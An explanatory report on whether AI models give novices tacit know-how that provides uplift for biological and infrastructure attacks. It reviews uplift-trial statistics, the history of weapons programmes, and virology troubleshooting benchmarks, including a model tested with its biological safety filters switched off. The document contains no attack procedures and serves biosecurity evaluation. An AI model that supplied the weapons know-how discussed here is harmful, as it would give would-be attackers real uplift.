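# Tacit knowledge in AI models and the help it gives non-experts in biological and infrastructure attacks

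## The question and how uplift is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer questions in biology and computer security that until recently needed a trained specialist. It is much less clear whether those answers let an untrained person carry out attacks that previously required training, either with biological agents or on the computers that run infrastructure such as water and power supply. Many people have been reassured by the idea that attackers would need tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have not written down or cannot fully put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers. That inexperience offers less protection if a model can supply the missing know-how, but without this ability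 even a model that outscores experts may be of little use to a beginner.

The dispute is over what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than they would with the other tools available to them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, quotes a similar definition, which measures human performance with a model "relative to status quo tools" such as internet search. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe both outcomes in one person. A novice who succeeds with a chatbot's help might have done just as well with a textbook and some videos.

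The word "uplift" is used more loosely than that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses. For example, the UK AI Safety Institute tied uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies. They call "human uplift study" a misnomer because the term presumes a gain and some of these studies find none.

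### From a model's knowledge to a release decision

A model can raise the risk of an attack only if it has the relevant knowledge. A novice must then ask for that knowledge, tell a good answer from a bad one, understand the answer well enough to act on it, and carry out the task successfully on a computer or in a laboratory. Even then, an attack becomes more likely only if someone who wants to commit one can also do everything else it requires. Developers usually have evidence about only some of these steps when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

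Help can leak away at every step. Suppose a model gives correct advice 80 per cent of the time, novices understand and follow correct advice half the time, and those who follow it succeed at the bench 40 per cent of the time. Then only 16 per cent of attempts succeed by that route, and a reader who saw only the 80 would badly misjudge the danger. The error can run the other way too. A laboratory trial in which novices fail does not show that the model lacked the knowledge, and a better way of asking might have drawn it out. (Getting from a model the best help it is able to give is known in the field as elicitation.)

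Four kinds of evidence each cover a different part of the chain. Tests of the model alone give it questions or tasks and score its output. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, for example, uses 100 routine laboratory tasks. Such tests are easy to repeat on the next model, but they don't involve novices. Trials on paper or computer tasks give a model to some people and not to others, then compare their answers or plans, though a good plan may still fail in practice. Hands-on trials make the same comparison with laboratory work, but they cost far more and use harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Only real incidents involve actual attackers, but they have no comparison group and often no record of what the model contributed.

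According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out steps itself using software tools, has started a biological-weapons project on its own initiative. This finding doesn't cover the more ordinary case of a person who quietly asks a chatbot for advice.

The last two steps of the chain need quantities that trials of novices cannot measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates a higher chance of success per attack from a larger number of attacks and from the ability to hit bigger, better-defended targets. A trial measures something close to the first, but not the other two. For the developer's decision, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies the logic of uplift to harm instead of task success. It subtracts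 the risk that would exist without the model from the risk with the model and its safeguards deployed.

### What the control group is allowed to use

Researchers compare groups because one person cannot work both with and without the model at the same time. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so that talent, motivation and prior knowledge should balance out on average. The result depends largely on what the control group, the people working without the model, may use instead.

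The same result can accurately be reported as a large uplift or almost none, depending on what the model is compared with. Suppose 30 per cent of novices complete a task with a model's help. If 5 per cent succeed with printed textbooks, the model adds 25 percentage points. If 20 per cent succeed with the open internet, it adds 10. If 28 per cent succeed with an older chatbot that anyone can already download, it adds 2.

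Trials differ in what they compare a model against. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which the control group had the ordinary internet, with language models blocked on both the study laptops and the network. In the planning exercise in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, ten participants had the company's new model, Beam, and ten had Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). The laboratory trial's design estimates how much language models add to ordinary internet access. Reflection's design estimates how much a new model adds when others are already available, which is closer to the decision a developer faces. But nobody in Reflection's analysis worked without a model, so its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help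 has to rest on how poor the plans were, not on the comparison between the two groups.

Comparing each model with its predecessors can hide how much risk builds up over time. If each release raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, five releases raise it by 10, but no developer ever reports an increase of more than 2. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that such comparisons can be useful for judging marginal risk but calls reliance on them for open-weight releases "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy." A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this gradual increase a "boiling frog" problem.

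An internet-only control group has its own weakness, because fewer and fewer people work that way. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its threshold at material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Read literally, that includes every free chatbot. However, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) puts Amazon's approach into practice with a control group that uses a traditional search engine. That is a defensible fixed baseline and probably the more cautious choice, since a weaker comparison tends to make uplift look larger. Readers still need to know which baseline was used to interpret the result.

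Other features of a trial can move the result without any change in the model:

- Members of the control group may use a chatbot anyway. In the invented example, if a fifth of an internet-only group cheats and does as well as the model group, its success rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent and the measured gain falls from 10 points to 8.
- Participants know whether they have the AI, so their expectations may alter how hard they try or how far they trust an answer. Skill with chatbots matters as well, and it grows from year to year.
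- A provider may update the model or tighten its refusals halfway through. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse far more often between the design of a study and its start.
- Researchers cannot recruit real attackers. They recruit students or other volunteers, and "novice" may mean anything from no relevant training to an unfinished degree in the subject.

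The difficulty of the task also limits how much uplift a trial can detect. If 95 per cent of the control group succeeds, a model can raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial with this problem, in which most volunteers without AI managed the procedure. If a task is so hard that nobody finishes it, both groups score zero even if the model helped with some of the steps.

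### Ratios, points and uncertainty

Suppose 30 of 100 novices succeed at a task with a model's help, and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, which here is 30 per cent over 20 per cent, or 1.5. The gain is the difference between the rates, 10 percentage points, or ten extra successes per 100 people. On a harder task, 4 in 100 might succeed with the model and 1 in 100 without it. The ratio is then 4, which sounds more alarming, but the gain is only 3 points, or three extra successes per 100 people.

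Readers need both the ratio and the gain in percentage points. A ratio with no starting rate can make a rare event sound common, and a small gain in points may still matter a great deal if one success could kill thousands. Some researchers also report an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. For success rates of 30 and 20 per cent, the odds ratio is 1.7 (30/70 divided by 20/80) and the risk ratio is 1.5. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, reports 4.16 times greater accuracy as its headline figure, with an interval for the odds ratio. Its adjusted accuracies, about 5 per cent without a model and just over 17 per cent with one, imply a risk ratio nearer 3.5 and a gain of about 12 points.

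All such figures come from a limited number of people, and another hundred volunteers would have produced somewhat different ones. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. The table gives approximate intervals for the invented trials and for a larger version of the easier one.

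| Successes with the model | Successes without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.5 (0.92 to 2.5) | 10 (−2 to 22) |
| 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 1.5 (1.3 to 1.8) | 10 (6 to 14) |
| 4 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 4 (0.45 to 35) | 3 (−1 to 7) |

A risk ratio of 1, or a gain of 0, would mean that the model made no difference. Both trials with 100 people per group have intervals that include these values, so by the usual convention their results are "not statistically significant". But the interval in the top row also includes a gain of 22 points, which would more than double the control group's success rate. The data are consistent with no effect, but they fit a large gain better than they fit harm. It would be a mistake to report this trial as proof that the model does not help.

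A credible interval has a more natural meaning, because it contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. To calculate it, the analyst states in advance how plausible different values are and then updates that judgement with the data, so the result depends partly on the starting judgement. For the trial in the top row, an analyst who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would end up about 95 per cent sure that the model helped. An analyst writing a conventional report would call the same data "not significant".

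Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true rates in two groups are 30 and 20 per cent, a trial with 100 people in each group has a power of about 37 per cent at the usual significance threshold. It would need nearly 300 in each group to reach the customary 80 per cent. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median total of 110 participants. In the smallest trials, one person can dominate the results. In Reflection's exercise, a single member of the Kimi group accounted for about 85 per cent of that group's combined score.

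*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree, report the size of an effect with its uncertainty interval, and apply a much stricter threshold than usual to new claims. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes a trial of a given size more likely to miss a real danger, which is a problem for developers worried about overlooking one. To keep the same power, the hypothetical trial would need about 500 people per group.

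Showing that a model gives no meaningful help requires a different test, called an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, such as 5 percentage points, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Two groups of 1,000 with 200 successes each would pass, because the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to 3.5 points. Two groups of 100 with 20 successes each would not pass, because the smaller samples would make the interval too wide.

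The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant difference in overall success. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that some observers took this as confirmation that tacit knowledge holds novices back, while others concluded that the models of the time were too weak. Success rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because either would produce the same totals.

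*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that studies should take several measurements during the procedure and record how participants actually used the model, rather than rely on one yes-or-no result. Such a record can show where novices got stuck and whether the advice was wrong or they failed to follow it. Establishing how often novices in general would succeed still requires enough participants and a well-chosen control group.

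## What tacit knowledge is and how far it has held back weapons makers

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name in the 1950s. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summed up the idea by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, for example, but could not describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi thought that scientists also depend on such knowledge and learn it largely by working beside people who have it.

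The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case of tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None of the teams succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unwritten. Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of how people deal with one another. They keep trade secrets, don't realise what a newcomer is missing, or have never had a reason to write it down. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A cyclist who memorised the physics of balance would still fall off, because nobody can work through the equations fast enough. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society, and people acquire it by living in that society.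 Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, takes a sense of what local drivers expect, which differs between Amsterdam and Beijing.

Biosecurity researchers use a similar division into weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is close to Collins's relational knowledge: it could be written down, but nobody has done so, or the record is hard to find. For example, a small company's backup program might freeze whenever the accounts software is open. Everyone in the office knows to close the accounts software first, but the manual doesn't mention it, so a new employee loses a morning until a colleague explains it in ten seconds. Much of what operators know about a particular industrial plant is like this. People often don't notice that they have this knowledge. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* that even arithmetic on a simple calculator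 takes considerable skill, which users take for granted. Someone who converts a height of 68 inches to centimetres and reads 172.72 on the display will write down 173 without thinking about why.

In both schemes, somatic tacit knowledge is skill of hand and eye that comes with practice. A fast typist, for example, may be unable to say which key is to the left of G without moving a finger. The usual laboratory example is using a pipette, a hand-held tool for drawing up and releasing small, measured amounts of liquid.

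Communal tacit knowledge, which lives in a team's shared practice, matches Collins's collective knowledge less closely. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, the cooks know who starts what and when, so a newcomer who had memorised every recipe would still slow them down. Nobody could fully spell out Collins's collective knowledge, whereas Jia and colleagues say that communal knowledge can, in principle, still be weak or somatic. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) describes communal knowledge as the product of combining many areas of expertise. On that view, an AI assistant might lower both the weak and the communal barriers because it can draw on many disciplines at once, but it could do little to supply muscle memory.

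How much a model could help one person depends on how a team's knowledge is defined. If that knowledge is only the sum of the members' specialisms, a model that has learned from all of those fields could stand in for missing colleagues. But one person with a chatbot gains much less if the knowledge consists of habits built up by working together, because there is no team to coordinate.

### How long the skills take to learn

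Whether people can explain a skill is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Hardly anyone can explain how to balance on a bicycle, yet most children learn to do it. Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio therefore proposed in October 2026 to rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn.

| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Separate hand skills with a clear standard of success | Days with supervision, weeks without |
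| Carrying out a workflow | Following a procedure in order and on time, without missing steps | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting it to different equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new failures | Working out what went wrong when no document covers it | Years |

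The times are practitioners' estimates, and Jia and colleagues base their account on about 60 years of combined laboratory work. The table runs from routine execution at the top, where repetition lowers the error rate, to expert judgement at the bottom. Jia and colleagues think the academic literature on tacit knowledge is often really about expert judgement, and that people who quote it then treat every skill in the table as equally hard to acquire.

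Troubleshooting, which means finding out why a procedure failed and what to change, appears at two very different places in the ranking. A beginner can learn to recognise a common failure in weeks or months because somebody has already described it and its remedy, but troubleshooting an undocumented failure takes years of experience. A good reference work, or a model trained on many of them, helps most obviously with documented failures.

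Sources disagree about how hard the simplest laboratory tasks are. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera uses pipetting to show how much feel even these tasks require. She reports that students sometimes try it more than 50 times before it works, and that practitioners go on refining their touch for particular materials for years. Her account is closer to SecureBio's than it looks, since a student could make 50 attempts in a day. A reader who has worked with DNA commented on the essay that most solutions need only basic hand-eye coordination. Olvera's more serious point is that a beginner can spoil delicate material without knowing it, which is more a problem of recognizing mistakes than of dexterity.

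### Copying the atomic bomb

The best-known argument that missing know-how can hold back a weapon comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if the existing designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Libraries would still hold the physics, but the designers' skill would be lost, and a later programme would have to reinvent much of it.

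Part of their evidence was the history of Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory. MacKenzie writes in the book version of the study that the first staffing plan, in 1942, had room for 43 people, including assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to do more of the processing on site, but the physicists had also badly underestimated the engineering.

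MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, who described a long apprenticeship. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful, and full training could take ten. Two interviewees estimated that the United States had between 50 and 70 good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. The knowledge was also partly communal, because younger designers took their results to senior ones for review and no design went into production without extensive criticism from colleagues.

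The spread of the atomic bomb gives a rough test of the argument, because copying should have been much quicker than inventing if written information were enough. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet designers, who had excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, set out to copy it. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

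This is good evidence that documents alone did not make the task easy, but weaker evidence of how much of the delay came from missing know-how. The Soviet Union also had to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by war, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can separate the time spent on design from the time spent on production. He also notes that the American designers had a motive to stress that their judgement was irreplaceable, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

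From the mid-1970s Iraq acquired a great deal of specialised equipment and searched the open literature thoroughly, but it still had no nuclear weapon by the 1991 Gulf War. MacKenzie emphasises its shortage of skilled staff, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the programme back.

Both successful copies were delayed. A state can usually tolerate a delay of a few years, but a small group that must hide and fund itself may give up or get caught. MacKenzie and Spinardi also limited their claim. Their interviewees had mostly worked on sophisticated weapons, and their research did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device reasonably quickly.

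### Biological programmes and their organisation

Adalja's book review *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) describes a question that audiences almost always ask him after talks on biological weapons: if making them is so easy, why has no large-scale attack occurred? He had never been satisfied with his own answer. He credits Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, with identifying the need for tacit knowledge in this field. For *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel went back to the scientists behind some much-publicised experiments and found that their success had depended on skills and local experience that the published papers barely recorded. She criticised threat assessments based on counts of equipment and publications, with little attention to the people who would have to use them.

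Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, extended the argument from individuals to organisations. She examined the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that success depends on how an organisation divides the work, manages its staff and lets them share what they learn. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she concludes that development is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a programme spends. She also argues that specialised knowledge is more valuable when working with living organisms than with more predictable materials.

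The Soviet programme had plenty of scientists and money, so a lack of either cannot easily explain its difficulties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then hid much of the work behind an organisation that passed as civilian. It spread the programme across military and nominally civilian institutes, and security rules kept staff at different sites from freely sharing the experience they needed from one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's chapter on the programme is subtitled "Failed Integration".

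"Failed" here means that the programme fell short of its own military aims. The work still caused harm, as in 1979, when an accidental release from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

Aum Shinrikyo is the most frequently cited case in discussions of small groups. According to Olvera, the cult had an estimated $1 billion, and its specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Members sprayed what they believed was a deadly biological agent from a Tokyo rooftop, but nobody was harmed. Olvera attributes the failure to errors at several steps, made by people who had strong formal qualifications but no experience of that particular work. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, an earlier article on the same theme, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that secrecy also hindered the cult, because a covert group restricts the flow of knowledge even more than an official programme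 does.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* suggests that Seiichi Endo, who led the cult's biological work, might have succeeded with an AI laboratory assistant that gave him tailored instructions and helped him troubleshoot. That is plausible for the technical errors, but less so for the bad management, which better advice to one scientist would not have fixed. The reader who disputed Olvera's account of pipetting thought the cult was so unusually incompetent that its failure is weak evidence about other groups, and pointed to a religious commune in Oregon whose members deliberately made about 750 people ill in 1984, without killing anyone. Aum itself went on to kill more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon in 1995.

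The rarity of biological attacks also doesn't prove that a lack of know-how prevents them. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports another reason practitioners mention, that these weapons are bad for most purposes. An attacker can't control when or where they take effect as well as with a bomb or a gun. If most violent people never try to use them, we can't infer much from the lack of successes about how many would fail.

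### The argument that the barrier is low

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a legitimate barrier for novices, but they object to relying on that barrier for tasks that may not require such judgement. In their view, the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which are common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, an international contest in engineering biology. Amateurs work in community laboratories or build their own. Jia and colleagues add that training material is easy to find, people can become competent in weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

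These figures show that a very large number of people already have basic training, so inexperience cannot protect against any of them who turn to violence. They are weaker evidence about a complete beginner working alone, because most students learn in equipped laboratories with teachers to correct them. SecureBio's own table gives days for manual techniques under supervision but weeks without it.

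Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and deny that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. An early version of their paper from June, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, defines tacit knowledge as skills from hands-on experience that people cannot easily put into words. The later version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which the American research organisation RAND published in December 2025, says that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security.

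They begin with a Norwegian ultranationalist who in 2011, without formal expertise, carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They then review past attempts to document laboratory work on viruses and argue that these show text can convey such tasks. From these examples they derive what they call "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model can describe in words, such as obtaining materials and performing procedures. Finally, they talked with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering a virus in the laboratory. They judged the advice accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user to develop biological weapons.

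The Norwegian case refutes the claim that an untrained person can never do demanding technical work from written sources. But it is one success, and it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. It also comes from chemistry. Olvera argues that a trace of contamination usually matters little in chemistry, whereas in biology an unwanted organism can multiply until it ruins the work.

The conversations tested only the models, and even accurate advice does not give a beginner manual skill. In the 2025 laboratory trial, Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong advice from the models had also held novices back.

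### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. MacKenzie and Spinardi, like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, mostly studied organisations that wanted dependable weapons, often in quantity. Those programmes needed expert judgement and communal knowledge, and lost time without them. Jia and colleagues are thinking of one person or a few people who need a procedure to work once and can tolerate failed attempts, which takes mainly weak tacit knowledge and basic hand skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the Soviet programme and Jia and colleagues' account of a lone graduate could therefore both be right.

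Differences in definition explain more of the disagreement. Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, a trick of the trade stops being tacit once somebody can easily explain it. The wider biosecurity definition still includes it as weak tacit knowledge, which protects people for as long as it stays hard to find. If a model can state the trick on request, that undermines the assumption that it will remain scarce, but doesn't show that historians were wrong to call it scarce in the past.

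Other disagreements are about facts. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest dangerous route needs no expert judgement, while Olvera says that many steps each require small judgements that people learn only by repetition. Outsiders can hardly check who is right, because a full public answer would have to describe the route.

They also differ on how far technology can replace practice. MacKenzie observed that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people systematise skills or build them into machines. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a recent example, AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. The person making a request needs less practical skill than before, but the staff needed that skill to build and configure the laboratory, prepare its supplies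 and step in when equipment failed. An attacker without such staff, or access to a laboratory that has them, would be closer to Iraq's position, with good equipment and too few people who could make it work.

It is harder to judge how far AI reduces the problems caused by secrecy. The covert programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes suffered because their members could not consult outsiders. A chatbot offers advice without the need to recruit anyone, so it may weaken a barrier that held back even groups with money and qualified staff. How much it does so depends on how good its advice is when something goes wrong, and this is also where Olvera and SecureBio disagree most. Olvera expects a person in an improvised laboratory to watch cultures fail for weeks without understanding why. Jia and colleagues reply that common failures have documented fixes, but they too say that diagnosing undocumented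 failures takes years of experience. If a model could diagnose those from a typed description, a novice could get the answer without that experience.

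## What troubleshooting tests show about the models themselves

Researchers have tested models' tacit knowledge by giving them written descriptions of failed experiments and asking what went wrong. On several of these tests, the best models now outscore nearly all the specialists who have taken them. This seems odd at first, because models learn from text and images, and tacit knowledge is supposed to be what nobody has written down.

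### How a model can hold unwritten know-how

Weak tacit knowledge is often recorded somewhere a beginner wouldn't look. The manual didn't include the fix for the freezing backup program, for example, but someone at another company may have complained about the freezing on a forum, and someone else may have blogged that they always close the accounts software before a backup. A person would have to find both posts and connect them. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, and linking the symptom to the cause helps it predict posts like these. It can therefore learn this link even if no single document states it.

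In laboratory work, too, students describe failures in their theses that journal articles leave out, and researchers swap advice on forums or post their lab notes. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, an account of the organisation's best-known test, explains the models' scores by proposing that they have combined hints from papers, forums and patents into the equivalent of conversations with hundreds of specialists. This is an interpretation, since outsiders cannot readily trace an answer back to the documents behind it. Developers also pay specialists to write and correct answers during training, and a specialist who explains why an answer is wrong may be putting something into words for the first time. A model may work out other answers from general principles, as an experienced biologist would with an unfamiliar failure.

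Somatic tacit knowledge still requires practice, even if a model describes the technique perfectly. Visual judgment is a partial exception, because a model that accepts photographs may detect a problem that a beginner would miss, though it can't give the beginner manual skill. Models also lack know-how that has never been shared outside one facility, such as a quirk of a particular machine, unless the user describes it.

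### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. According to SecureBio, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. The organisers then gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed any the non-experts could answer. This left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. The test covers methods that could be used for either medicine or weapons, along with closely related ones, but leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of material the organisers thought too hazardous.

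Each question describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Between four and ten statements follow, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which was published with the company's current flagship model and describes its tests and safeguards. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

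SecureBio had 36 virologists answer questions in the specialties they had named as their own, with access to the internet. None had helped to write or review the questions they answered, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the test. The experts averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test. It beat 94 per cent of the experts when SecureBio compared it with each one on the questions that expert had answered.

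A model can score twice as high as experts without knowing twice as much, because strict scoring turns a moderate lead on each judgement into a large one on the test. Suppose every question had five statements and the experts judged each one correctly 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others. They would get only 22 per cent of the questions entirely right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). A model that judged 85 per cent of the statements correctly would get 44 per cent of the questions right.

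The experts' low average is also a reason to question the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it because they had learned from so many people. Some answers in the key may instead be wrong, or reflect the habits of a few laboratories. SecureBio noticed that models consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions, and it began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

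Even so, VCT is probably the most informative public test of its kind. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They rated VCT well above two other common tests. In their view, one of these often resembles a science quiz, and the other builds on published information about general biology.

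The 2025 scores are now out of date. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and the model outscored every expert who had taken VCT. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for the next model, and OpenAI measured an even higher score for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

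| Who or what took the test | Date | VCT score | Position among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 2025 | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | Above 94% of them |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | Above all of them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | Above all of them |
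| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | Above the 80th percentile, the only comparison OpenAI gives |

When SecureBio tested older models, it found that Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored the median expert. Google had released that model in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published a test that could have shown this.

SecureBio has built a similar test outside virology, covering the everyday methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 per cent on it, again more than any expert. The model scored 64.7 per cent on a third test, about work with human pathogens of particular concern.

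Small differences between published scores mean little, because developers don't always use the same version of the test or run it the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, uses only the text questions from a version with 279 questions instead of 322. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the text questions, close to their average on the full test, so their difficulty does not seem to come from interpreting images.

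### What "90% better" means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs its own private tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes the best systems as "up to 90% better than human experts" at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. This figure is relative to the experts' score. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 44 per cent on the biology troubleshooting questions, so a score almost 90 per cent higher is a little over 80 per cent, a gain of about 40 percentage points. In chemistry, where the experts scored 38 per cent, the same relative gain would be about 34 points.

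The questions are open-ended. A model first outperformed the experts in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested could do so. However, other language models graded the answers, and AISI says that checking the quality of such graders remains a significant part of its work. If the graders give higher marks to long, fluent answers, they will overrate chatbots relative to experts who write short ones. AISI also keeps the questions private and reports trends without naming models, so outsiders can't check how large this effect might be.

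A second set of questions is closer to a beginner's situation. Each pairs a photograph with a question, worded as a novice might ask it, about a problem novices meet when following a procedure, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. For a long time, models gave much worse advice on these than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would have. In mid-2025 they first beat the experts, who had scored 42, 48 and 64 per cent on the three tasks. Models had passed experts on the text questions about a year earlier, which suggests that they learned to interpret a picture of a problem more slowly than a description of it.

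### The tests in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI believes that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. It uses four tests, including VCT, to measure them, and sets a threshold for each test based on how well experts did.

| Test | Questions | Threshold from experts | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
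|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322, choosing all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, four choices each | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting is the most direct attempt to measure unpublished know-how. OpenAI wrote the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never released the questions, so models cannot have learned the answers from a copy online. To answer some questions, an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field, and only someone who had tried the procedure would know the answers to others. The 80 per cent threshold is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question, so a model has to beat a panel's vote,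 which is usually harder than beating one of its members.

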